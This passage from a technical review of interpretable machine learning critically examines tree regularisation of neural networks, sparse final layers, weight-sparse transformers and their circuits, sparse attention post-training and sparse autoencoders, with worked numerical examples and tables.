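There is less evidence on rules. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) compared twelve interpretable methods on eight tasks in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*. The strongest rule learner was SLIPPER, an algorithm from 1999, followed by CORELS. SLIPPER adds rules one at a time, giving more weight to examples the existing rules get wrong, and uses cross-validation to decide when to stop. Its rules have numerical weights that a reader has to add up to reach a prediction, so comparing it with CORELS by number of rules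 understates the work SLIPPER requires of the reader.

Kumar and colleagues then had a large language model write the rules in place of SLIPPER's search. When both used samples of 100 examples per rule, with 1,200 training examples in total, the language model's rules had an average error of 22.5%, against 23.4% for the search. The median number of rules in a set ranged from 4.5 to 13.5, depending on the conditions. Replacing the names of features and labels with arbitrary identifiers raised the error, which suggests that the language model used prior knowledge of what the features mean. The penalties on leaves, rules and coefficients do not use this information.

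## Training a neural network to behave like a short decision tree

A penalty on leaves or rules works because the trained model has leaves or rules to count, but a neural network has neither. It multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through simple curves, and repeats this over several layers, often with many thousands of weights in all. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu and colleagues therefore based their penalty, tree regularisation, on the network's behaviour instead of its parts. The penalty depends on how many questions a decision tree needs to imitate the network.

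Craven and Shavlik fitted trees to networks in 1996, but only after the networks had been trained. Training a network only for accuracy does nothing to make it behave like a small tree, so a tree that imitates it tends to be either very large or often wrong about the network's predictions. Tree regularisation changes the network during training so that a short tree can match it. This produces two models, a network that makes the predictions and a tree that people read. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, gives the usual reason for using such a stand-in, which is that the user can reason with the simple model instead of querying the complicated one.

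### Computing the penalty

Training minimises the usual objective, here the total loss plus λ × Ω(W), where W stands for the network's weights. The penalty takes three steps to compute:

1. Run the network on a reference set of N inputs from the training data, and round each output to yes or no.
2. Fit a decision tree T to these inputs and outputs. The labels come from the network and not from the data, so the tree imitates the network's mistakes too.
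3. Compute the tree's average path length over the same inputs:

Ω(W) = (1/N) Σₙ questions(T, xₙ)

Suppose a network assesses 1,000 loan applicants. In the tree that imitates it, 200 applicants get their answer after one question, 500 after two and 300 after three, so Ω is 0.2×1 + 0.5×2 + 0.3×3 = 2.1. If a change to the weights makes the third question unnecessary, Ω falls to 0.2×1 + 0.8×2 = 1.8. At λ = 100 this reduces the penalty by 30, so the change improves the objective if the total loss rises by less than 30.

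Wu and colleagues fitted the trees with a standard CART-style program and then pruned them. They required each leaf to contain at least 1,000 training records for their medical data and 5,000 for speech. These minimums keep the trees small, but a tree can't have a separate leaf for a smaller group of records, even if the network treats that group differently.

They preferred average path length to node count because it is the number of steps a person takes to simulate a typical prediction. In a journal article that extends the method, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021) also tried penalising the node count. With this penalty, raising λ on four benchmark data sets made the networks jump from accurate and complicated to simple and inaccurate, with few in between. They attribute this partly to the node count varying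 more than the path length, which makes it harder to estimate during training. But they plotted accuracy against path length, so they judged the node penalty by the quantity that the other penalty is designed to reduce. The comparison doesn't show which penalty gives networks that people find easier to follow.

### Estimating the path length

Networks train by gradient descent, which works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the objective, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. This fails for Ω because a tiny change in a weight usually changes none of the yes-or-no answers, so the tree and its path length stay the same and the slope is zero. When an answer does flip, the tree changes shape and the path length jumps. Wu and colleagues also tried methods that need no gradient, but these were either far too slow or got stuck in poor solutions that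 depended on the starting point.

Their solution was to train a second, smaller network to estimate the path length. Its input is the full list of the first network's weights, and its output is a single number, Ω̂(W). Since it is a neural network, it has a gradient. Its own training examples are pairs of weight settings Wⱼ and true path lengths Ω(Wⱼ), which the program gets by running the three steps above. It minimises

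Σⱼ (Ω(Wⱼ) − Ω̂(Wⱼ; ξ))² + ε‖ξ‖²

where ξ stands for the second network's own weights and the last term keeps them small. The main network then trains on its loss plus λ × Ω̂(W), and the program updates the second network from time to time as the first one changes.

This is a hard thing to estimate. The largest sepsis network had 41,400 weights, and the second network typically had about 100 examples from which to learn how all of them affect the path length. Wu and colleagues used several fixes:

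- Early in training, when examples are scarce, they added random weight settings and settings from separately trained networks without a penalty.
- Later, they discarded old examples, which no longer resembled the current network, and retrained the second network at regular intervals.
- They kept the second network small, with 25 hidden units. A version with 100 units was extremely accurate for a few iterations and then quickly got worse.

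These fixes were not enough. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) report that even with a single second network, the estimate was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and repeated runs often reached different solutions, "making tree regularization unreliable". The original paper had called the trees stable because, with a strong penalty, seven of ten runs on a toy problem gave trees with exactly the same structure.

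The regional paper replaced the random examples with mixtures of recent weight settings, which stay close to the current network. This cut the mean squared error of the estimate from 0.069 to 0.015, which reduced the typical error from about a quarter of a question to an eighth. The tree-fitting program also added error because it considers a random subset of features at each split and so can return different trees for the same network. Fixing the random seed cut the error from 0.116 to 0.024. More thorough pruning also helped by removing branches that lengthen the paths without changing the answers.

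### Accuracy at short path lengths

The experiments compare the tree penalty with L1 and with L2, which penalises the squares of the network's weights. They measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

Wu and colleagues first tested the tree penalty on a toy problem. They scattered 500 points over a square and labelled those above a parabola as positive. They then flipped 10% of the labels near the curve so that an overcomplicated network would fit the noise. With a strong tree penalty, the network's decision boundary became a few horizontal and vertical steps, because each split in a tree tests one coordinate. L1 gave sharper boundaries and L2 rounder ones, and both became too simple to be accurate as λ rose. At average path lengths below five, the tree penalty gave the highest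 AUC.

A second toy problem used sequences in which the correct answer is yes when a hidden process is in the first of its five states and the first feature is on. Under a strong penalty, the network's tree tested whether the first feature was on, the fourth was on and the fifth was off. This tree misses about half of the true cases because, according to the probabilities in the journal article, the fourth feature is on only half the time in the first state. The article therefore overstates the result when it describes the tree as recovering the process that generated the data.

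The real data sets also consisted of sequences. One has hourly measurements for 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, and the network predicts five outcomes, including death in hospital and the need for a ventilator. Another covers 53,236 patients with HIV and 15 outcomes. The third contains speech from 630 people, and the network distinguishes stop consonants, such as "b" and "d", from other sounds. All three tasks used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and keep a memory of earlier steps.

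In the first version of *Optimizing for Interpretability*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) report that the tree penalty beat L1 and L2 penalties on the sepsis and speech tasks by 0.05 to 0.15 AUC at path lengths of 20 to 30. The gain was 0.03 to 0.15 at path lengths of 10 to 15 for predicting low immune cell counts in HIV patients. The original paper gives a smaller gain for sepsis, 0.05 to 0.1, but at path lengths of 2 to 10.

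The original paper counted trees with path lengths up to 25 as small enough to simulate by hand. By 2021, Wu and colleagues thought that a person might manage 10, but that anything beyond 20 would be extremely hard to follow, if not impossible. On speech, they could only reduce the path length from 60 to 30 before accuracy suffered too much, and they accept that 30 is still too long to be interpretable.

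The appendix of the original paper reports how much the penalty reduced accuracy on the sepsis data. The path lengths below are totals over the five outcomes, so the average per outcome is a fifth of the figure shown.

| Model | AUC, ventilator | AUC, death in hospital | Total path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, no penalty | 0.878 | 0.733 | 94.2 |
| Network, λ = 2,000 | 0.834 | 0.723 | 48.2 |
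| Network, λ = 5,000 | 0.675 | 0.655 | 26.1 |
| Network, λ = 8,000 | 0.503 | 0.530 | 13.4 |
| Decision tree fitted to the data | 0.851 | 0.702 | 76.2 |
| Logistic regression | 0.824 | 0.698 | 32.5 |

At λ = 2,000 the average path is about 10 questions per outcome and the loss of accuracy is modest. Shortening the path to five questions lowers AUC on ventilators by about 0.2. Logistic regression, a linear model that outputs probabilities, does surprisingly well. Its total path length is 32.5, and the penalised networks closest to it in length have either much longer paths and a slightly higher AUC, or slightly shorter paths and much lower accuracy. A doctor could also read its coefficients without a tree.

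The penalty did better on speech. At λ = 500, the network had an AUC of 0.900 with a path length of 28, while a decision tree fitted to the data had an AUC of 0.867 with a path length of 59. Without a penalty, the network reached 0.962 with a path length of 69. On HIV, the effect depended on the outcome being predicted. At λ = 8,000, where the total path length was 7.4, the AUC for death was still 0.741, but the AUC for a low immune-cell count had fallen to 0.500, which is no better than guessing.

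Wu and colleagues got their shortest paths from a hybrid model. A hidden Markov model, which sorts time steps into a fixed number of states, makes a first prediction, and a tree-penalised network corrects it. On speech, one hybrid reached 0.929 with a path length of 10, but that length covers only the correction. A reader simulating the whole prediction would also have to follow the Markov model, which had 50 states. A tree that imitated a standalone Markov model of that size had a path length of 64.

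Training with the tree penalty took longer, but not prohibitively so. An epoch (one pass through the data) on the speech task took 3,977 seconds with the penalty and 2,116 with L2. The first figure includes retraining the second network, which happened once every 25 epochs, so the average epoch took about 2,191 seconds. The paper's summary that the method takes less than twice as long as L2 is true for speech but not for sepsis, where an epoch with retraining took 2,015 seconds, compared with 822 without the penalty. These timings are for networks with 10 hidden states, while the main experiments used 75 or 100.

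### A separate tree for each region

A single short tree may be too crude for all of a hospital's patients. Doctors don't expect the same rules to apply to surgical and non-surgical patients, or to mild and severe cases. The regional version of the penalty therefore divides the inputs into groups that experts choose in advance, fits a separate tree to the network's answers in each group, and penalises long trees in every group.

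Adding up the path lengths of the regions works badly, though it seems the natural method. Suppose the trees for two regions have average path lengths of 2 and 8. Training can take 2 off the sum by shortening the second tree to 6, or by making the network give everyone in the first region the same answer, which needs no questions. If the first region is small or easy, giving everyone in it the same answer may add less to the loss. Wu and colleagues saw one region collapse to a single answer in this way on a toy problem. In a hospital, such a model would be useless for an entire group of patients.

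They chose instead to penalise only the region with the longest average path:

Ω(W) = max over regions r of Ωᵣ(W)

In the example, Ω is 8, and giving up on the first region doesn't reduce it. The papers call the maximum an L0 norm, but it is the L∞ norm. The L0 "norm" counts the nonzero entries. For path lengths of 2, 5 and 8, L0 is 3, L1 is 15 and L∞ is 8.

Using the maximum slows training because the penalty applies to only one region at a time. While training simplifies that region, another grows more complicated, and this keeps alternating. Networks needed around 900 epochs to settle, nine times as many as with other penalties. Replacing the maximum with a function called sparsemax brought training down to about as many epochs as the other penalties needed. Sparsemax turns the path lengths into weights that add up to one, most of them exactly zero. A region gets some weight only if its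 path length is within one question of the longest. For path lengths of 8, 7.6 and 3, the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. For 8, 6 and 3, they are 1, 0 and 0, as with the maximum. Softmax, a smoother alternative, gives every region some weight, and it over-simplified the easy regions just as the sum did.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with five rectangles side by side, some shifted up and some down. The network has to learn from 250 noisy examples which points lie inside them. Each rectangle is a region, and the path length is the average over all five.

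| Penalty | Test accuracy | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 17.9 |
| L2 | 0.86 | 16.1 |
| One tree for all inputs | 0.85 | 6.3 |
| Sum over regions | 0.92 | 10.1 |
| Longest region (maximum) | 0.93 | 8.1 |
| Longest regions (sparsemax) | 0.93 | 8.2 |

The regional penalty gains eight points of accuracy over the single tree but adds about two questions. It also has an advantage over the others because the designer specifies where each rectangle begins and ends. Wu and colleagues concede in a footnote that very careful tuning of the single-tree penalty might find the same structure, though not reliably.

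On four benchmark data sets, the regional penalty again gave the most accurate networks at short path lengths, and the single-tree penalty remained less accurate even with the region added as an extra feature. A clustering algorithm chose the regions in those tests, however, and Wu and colleagues insist that regions should be categories people understand. For sepsis they used three levels of organ failure or five types of care unit, and for HIV four levels of immune-cell count. Each region needs its own second network, which adds to training time. On sepsis, updating five of these networks took about 46 seconds, against 2.4 seconds for an ordinary epoch with L2.

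### How well the tree describes the network

Reading the tree tells someone about the network only to the extent that their predictions agree. On test data, fidelity, the share of predictions on which they agree, ranged from 0.81 for in-hospital deaths among sepsis patients to 0.93 for several other outcomes. It was 0.85 on speech and averaged 0.89 for the regional trees. A doctor who simulated the sepsis mortality tree perfectly would still mispredict the network's output about 19% of the time.

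Even the higher fidelity figures need to be compared with a baseline. The tree that Wu and colleagues print for patients' maximum dose of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) shows that the network gives the same answer for more than nine in ten hourly records. A tree with no splits that always gave that answer would have a fidelity above 0.9 too. Recurrent networks are also hard to imitate with a decision tree because they use information from earlier hours, while the printed sepsis trees use only age and current measurements.

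Wu and colleagues don't aim for perfect fidelity, because a network that always agreed with its tree would be no better than the tree, and they hope it can do better on the hard cases. In the journal article they add that a hospital can run both models on every patient and take more care when the models disagree. This is a sensible precaution and would expose the 19%, but it leaves the doctor without an explanation for those patients, who may well be the ones for whom an explanation is most useful. Agreement also doesn't prove that the network relied on the same measurements as the tree.

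An alternative is to discard the network and use the tree as the model. On the vasopressor task, the journal article compares the penalised network, the tree that imitates it, and a CART tree fitted directly to the data. At short path lengths the network and its tree performed similarly, and at medium ones the imitating tree beat the CART tree. Used this way, tree regularisation is an indirect method of training a better decision tree, and the tree's fidelity to the network no longer matters. But CART is a weak baseline. The comparison omitted exact search methods, which also beat CART and would have been a fairer test.

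### What the clinicians said

The human evidence in all four papers consists of comments from individual doctors. A sepsis specialist found it sensible that the ventilator tree used oxygen, carbon dioxide and breathing rate. The mortality tree puzzled him because it gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk of death and some with organ failure a low one. This led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. Readable models are useful for prompting such hypotheses, but the mortality tree had a fidelity of 0.81, so the network might not follow the same odd rules.

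For the regional version, an intensive-care doctor said the regions matched how he already thought about patients. He asked whether oxygen could appear higher up in a tree, and suggested new regions. An HIV specialist could simulate the trees' logic. Shown two trees for the same high-risk group, he preferred the one from the penalised network to one fitted directly to the data, because its questions captured more about the virus's genetics. The penalty doesn't measure the content of the questions.

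The peer-reviewed 2021 article contains no controlled study either. Nobody timed the doctors, scored their answers, or gave them trees from networks with other penalties for comparison. The experiments measure simulatability by average path length, the same quantity that the tree penalty minimises. (The article says that it uses this measure "coincidentally".) L1 and L2 were not designed to shorten paths, so their worse results are unsurprising. The accuracy results show that the method gives better predictions at a given path length, but not that people find the networks easier to follow.

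### From human effort to an estimate

Between a person's understanding of the network and the number that training lowers, there is a series of substitutions:

| Quantity of interest | What replaces it | How the replacement can fail |
|---|---|---|
| What a person can do with the network | Whether they can work out its answers | A person can apply a rule correctly without noticing that it is dangerous |
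| Effort to work out the network's answers | Effort to work out the tree's answers | The tree and the network disagree |
| Effort to follow the tree | Average number of questions | Some questions are harder than others, and a low average can hide a few very long paths |
| Shortest tree that imitates the network | The tree that a greedy program finds | The program may find a longer tree, or a different one each time |
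| Path length for future inputs | Path length for training inputs | The population changes |
| True path length | The second network's estimate | The estimate is wrong or out of date |
| How the path length responds to the weights | The slope of the estimate | An estimate can be close to the true value and still slope the wrong way |

Failures in the last two rows do limited damage, because the designer can fit a fresh tree when training ends and count its questions. A bad estimate may waste a training run, but it can't lead the designer to mistake a complicated network for a simple one. Fidelity is just as easy to check, and Wu and colleagues checked it. They could also have measured path lengths on a new population or tried a better tree-fitting program.

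The first and third rows are about people, so no computation can check them. The papers justify the third on the grounds that simulating a tree means stepping through its questions, and path length counts those steps exactly. That is true, but using path length to measure effort assumes that every step is equally hard. Lage and colleagues later found that the proxy that best matches people's response times varies between data sets.

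The argument also assumes that the questions in the tree mean something to the reader, which Wu and colleagues name as a limitation. In their experiments with images, a tree that tested single pixels would have been useless to a person, so they divided pictures of digits and clothes into boxes and had the tree test the average brightness of each box. Stronger penalties gave trees that used fewer boxes, often over prominent parts of the picture.

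### Shortening the chain

Other researchers have tried to remove some of these substitutions. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, object that training two interdependent networks takes a lot of time and careful tuning. Their penalty needs no second network, because they compute it directly from the weights:

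λ₁ Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖₁ + λₒ Σₗ ‖WₗᵀWₗ − I‖₁

Here Wₗ holds the weights of layer l, with one column for each unit, and I is the identity matrix. The first term is an ordinary L1 penalty. If it leaves a unit in the first layer with only one non-zero weight, that unit responds to a single feature, much like a question in a tree. On its own, the L1 penalty could leave many units responding to the same feature. The second term prevents that by pushing the columns towards orthogonality, so that units respond to different things.

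Schaaf and colleagues compared their penalty with tree regularisation on the parabola problem, and with other penalties on data sets of 150 to 100,000 examples. They report smaller trees and higher fidelity than with the other regularisers. The last two rows of the table don't apply to their method, but it introduces a new substitution. The penalty is calculated without a tree, and relies on sparse, orthogonal weights to produce a network that a small tree can imitate. The reasoning is clearest for the first layer, since units in later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones and don't correspond to single features. Their evidence about readers is no stronger than that of Wu and colleagues, as they judged comprehensibility by path length and by inspecting the trees.

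Another approach makes the tree part of the model. Neural-backed decision trees (Wan et al., 2020) replace a network's final layer with a tree that can be trained by gradient descent. Because this tree performs the network's last step, its output can't differ from the network's, as the output of a separate imitation could. The earlier layers remain as hard to interpret as before.

The 2026 survey cites a result by Vidal and Schiffer (2020) that for any random forest or set of boosted trees, there is a single decision tree of minimal size that gives the same answers on every input. This tree has perfect fidelity but may still be too large to read. Checking whether a tree always gives the same answers as an ensemble is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* contrasts this with comparing two single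 trees, which is quick because a program only has to inspect their leaves.

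## Sparse weights and activations inside neural networks

A short tree that imitates a network does not show how the network works internally. Other researchers restrict the network's own parts and then try to interpret them. They usually limit either the number of non-zero weights (the connections between units) or the number of units active on a given input.

Limiting the number of nonzero weights or active units reduces what a reader has to follow. A unit in an ordinary (dense) layer may add up 1,000 inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. If 995 of those weights are zero, only five inputs affect the unit, and a reader can list them. If all the weights remain but only 10 of the layer's 1,000 units are active on a typical input, a single prediction is quick to trace, but understanding the whole layer still means studying 1,000 units. Similarly, a decision tree with a short average path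 is usually quick to trace for one prediction, but it may still have many nodes to study.

Tracing a network's connections helps only if its units have identifiable meanings. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a unit in Inception v1, an image network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of units. For example, two units can represent three concepts whose directions are 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present at strength 1, the other two each register at −0.5, which does little harm if the three rarely occur together.

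In theory, sparse weights should discourage superposition, because a limit on connections favours networks that keep concepts separate. If a network spreads a concept over ten units, every later unit that uses the concept needs ten connections, whereas it would need only one if the concept had its own unit.

### Pruned image networks and sparse final layers

Engineers have long pruned trained networks, deleting the least important weights to save memory and computation. In 2019, Jonathan Frankle and David Bau tested whether pruning also made the units easier to interpret. They used network dissection, which compares the parts of an image where a unit is most active with regions that people have labelled ("dog", "striped"), and counts the units that closely match a label. Removing most of the weights from ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, did not increase this count. It stayed about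 the same until more than 90% of the weights were gone and accuracy had begun to fall. A program did the matching, and the study did not test whether people could predict the network's answers from its units.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, did test people. They changed only the last layer, which in most classifiers is a linear model. In ResNet-50 it takes 2,048 features from the earlier layers and adds them up with a separate set of coefficients for each class. Wong and colleagues kept the earlier layers as they were and refitted the last one with a penalty called the elastic net:

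λ × [ α‖β‖₁ + ½(1 − α)‖β‖₂² ]

Here β holds the coefficients. The first term is the L1 penalty, the second is the L2 penalty, and α sets the balance between them. The layer was fitted at many values of λ, and the sparsest version whose accuracy was within 5% of the best was chosen.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this left 20 to 30 features per class and lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%. On a dataset of ten kinds of places, accuracy fell further, from 83.3% to 77.4%. For detecting insults in online comments, the sparse layer raised accuracy from 72.7% to 77.1%.

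Wong and colleagues found that it can be badly misleading to leave the layer dense and look only at its largest coefficients, as credit companies do when they give an applicant the main reasons for a refusal. Their dense model classified film reviews as positive or negative with 91.5% accuracy, but this fell to 53.1%, close to guessing, when it used only the five features with the largest coefficients. The sparse version scored 90.4% both with all its features and with only its top five.

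In the human study, paid annotators saw pictures of five features that the layer used to recognise a class, along with their coefficients, but were not told the class. They then chose which of three photographs best matched the features. An answer counted as correct if it was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for that class, whether or not the photograph belonged to it. Over 1,000 tasks for each layer, annotators were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing.

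This does measure simulatability, though narrowly. Five features make up a much larger part of a sparse layer than of a dense one, so the annotators also saw more of the sparse model. They could judge the features only from pictures, because the layers that compute them were as complicated as before.

The sparse layers also helped the researchers find mistakes, which is closer to understanding the model. One model for detecting toxic comments was known to treat mentions of religions and nationalities as signs of toxicity, and other researchers had retrained it to correct this. When Wong and colleagues fitted a sparse layer to the retrained model, they found that such words made up 43% of the word clouds for features that counted as evidence against toxicity. Adding the word "christianity" to some toxic comments made the model classify them as non-toxic.

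### Transformers with few connections

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called channels, for each one. Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. Between the attention layers, MLP layers, which contain the neurons, change each token's list separately.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code with nearly all their weights at zero. They capped the number of non-zero weights instead of using a penalty. After each training step, they kept the largest weights by magnitude in each matrix and set the rest to zero. If a matrix may keep two weights and a step leaves it with 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.05, the last two become zero, though they can return if a later step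 makes them large enough. The cap tightens gradually until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. OpenAI's companion article, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), describes the aim as a few dozen connections per neuron, compared with thousands in an ordinary network.

To measure how readable the models were, Gao and colleagues looked for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. A search then finds a small circuit for each task:

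1. It attaches an on-off switch to every node. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a channel.
2. When a switch is off, it replaces the node's value with that node's average over the training data, so the node carries no information about the input.
3. It adjusts the switches, but not the model's weights, to lower the loss on the task plus a penalty on the size of the circuit.

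On-off switches, like the number of questions in a tree, have no slope that training can follow, so the search uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The target is normally a loss of 0.15, which means a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

The interpretability score is the geometric mean, across tasks, of the number of edges (non-zero weights between nodes) in each task's circuit. Using a geometric mean keeps one huge circuit from dominating the score. By this measure, sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same overall loss on Python code. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on that circuit's task.

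With the model's total size fixed, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and their sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. They don't expect the method ever to produce a leading model. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports good accuracy on a narrow family of tasks with 75% of the weights at zero, but lower accuracy at the same sparsity when the training data were broader.

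Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", so they also read three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

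Researchers predicted a flaw in the circuit for closing lists by reading it. The circuit chooses between one closing bracket, for a flat list, and two, for a list inside a list, by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. In simplified form, one opening bracket among ten tokens gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model can set a threshold in between. But two brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and in tests it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite error. The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

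Predicting a model's mistakes on new inputs is stronger evidence of understanding than a small edge count. But the researchers who interpreted the circuits had also built the models, and they chose circuits that looked simple. For the list circuit, they traced a few channels with 283 connections to the rest of the network, and they thought the circuit would be hard to find without knowing the task in advance.

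They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges" that translate between their internal values at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and carried that change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change on a second task had a weaker effect.

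### Whether the circuits are real

The search can return any set of nodes that gives the right answers, which may not be the set the full model uses. Suppose four nodes contribute +3, −3, +2 and −1 to the correct answer, for a total of +1. A circuit that keeps only the third node also favours the correct answer but omits most of the computation.

A 2026 replication using small models trained on simple English stories suggests that this is a serious problem. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third, and the circuits looked readable. But the search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy on this task, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version, choosing "he" or "she".

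Some nodes also behaved differently in the circuit than in the full model. One was active for women's names in the circuit but for men's names in the full model. In another circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, although it had focused on the name in the full model.

The clearest test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The search used only sentences that paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 even when both people had the same gender, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. Across 100 searches from different starting points, many of the resulting circuits almost always chose the wrong pronoun for same-gender pairs,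 so a reader could understand one of these circuits perfectly and still be wrong about the full model.

The replication replaced the values of deleted nodes with zero rather than their average because this usually gave smaller circuits, but it may also have made the circuits less faithful. The findings are therefore stronger evidence against the search method and the score than against sparse training. Searching directly for the smallest circuit can produce one that is easy to read because it leaves out what the model does.

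### Describing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ask whether they can briefly describe when a single weight matters across all the kinds of text the model was trained on, rather than on a chosen task. Their program sets the weight to zero, finds the places in the text where the model's predictions change most, and passes these to a large language model, which writes up to 100 candidate descriptions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'", as short pieces of Python code.

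The program then tests each description by restoring the weight in only some parts of the text. Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the description applies cuts the increase to 0.0001, the description accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. If restoring it only where the description doesn't apply cuts the increase to 0.0008, those places account for 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, so 0.8. A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. Without the second condition, the description "always" would pass for any weight, because it would account for the whole effect.

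The table gives the share of non-zero weights that passed. The strictest test requires a reliably high average score over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

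The sparse models do much better. The ranking stayed the same whichever of four language models wrote the descriptions, although the rates changed by up to 30 percentage points. Part of the gap probably comes from measurement. A dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so each weight's effect is tiny and hard to distinguish from noise. Even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights failed the strictest test, though some may have a meaning that the code can't easily express, such as being inside an open string.

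These results rest on a language model's descriptions and on measured changes in loss, and did not require a person to understand anything. The descriptions also cover only where a weight matters, not what it does there. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and the descriptions of its nine incoming weights mostly group the numbers by how many digits they have. This is informative, but a reader would have to combine all nine descriptions to understand the neuron.

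Reading weights directly can also mislead because a large weight may do nothing useful. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, rewrites a one-layer transformer as a table of direct effects between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. In this table, the token "IN" most strongly promotes the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model normally outweigh this effect. Deleting the 70% of entries with the least effect on predictions raised the loss by only 0.01. But the table still had more helpful entries than the original model's 2.9 million parameters, far too many to read.

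### Sparse attention in existing models

Starting with a trained model avoids most of the cost that Gao and colleagues ran into. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, continue training an existing language model so that its attention heads connect far fewer pairs of tokens. In ordinary attention, each token takes in at least a little information from every token before it. Draye and colleagues add a gate for each pair of tokens, which is either open or shut, and the model learns the probability that it opens. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a target:

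minimise (expected open gates) + λ × (loss − target)

Here λ multiplies the loss instead of the penalty, and the program adjusts it automatically towards a target loss that the designer considers acceptable. If the loss is below the target, λ falls and training shuts more gates. If the loss rises above the target, λ rises and training prioritises accuracy. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess a penalty strength.

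The method left 0.22% of the connections in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 0.44% in OLMo, which has 7 billion parameters. The loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.24 to 2.29 in OLMo. In a text of 512 tokens, an attention head can connect each token to itself and every earlier token, which makes about 131,000 possible pairs. If the percentages are shares of these pairs, OLMo's heads kept about 580 each, or roughly one per token.

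Circuits that accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections. Besides these measurements of size, Draye and colleagues show examples that look easier to follow, including a toy model that adds two-digit numbers, but they didn't test whether readers find them easier. The MLP layers keep all their weights, so knowing which token a head reads from doesn't explain what the model does with the information.

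### Sparse autoencoders

Limits on activations have a longer history in language models. In 2022, Anthropic researchers replaced the usual activation function in the MLP layers with SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's input by its share in a softmax over the layer, so that large values suppress smaller ones. People could quickly form a clear hypothesis about 60% of neurons, up from 35%, and the model performed about as well. This result relied on human judgement, but forming a hypothesis is easier than using it to predict correctly. The change may also have made other concepts harder to find by pushing them into small activations.

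A sparse autoencoder leaves the original network unchanged. It is a second network that rewrites the first one's activations as a combination of many more units, called latents, with only a few active at a time. If x is a list of activations, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)  and  x̂ = W₂f + b

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so f has no negative entries. The constants b and c are learned. The first term of the objective measures how badly x̂ reconstructs x, and the second is an L1 penalty on the latents. Each column of W₂ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. These columns are kept at length one during training because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging W₂ to compensate. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest latents.

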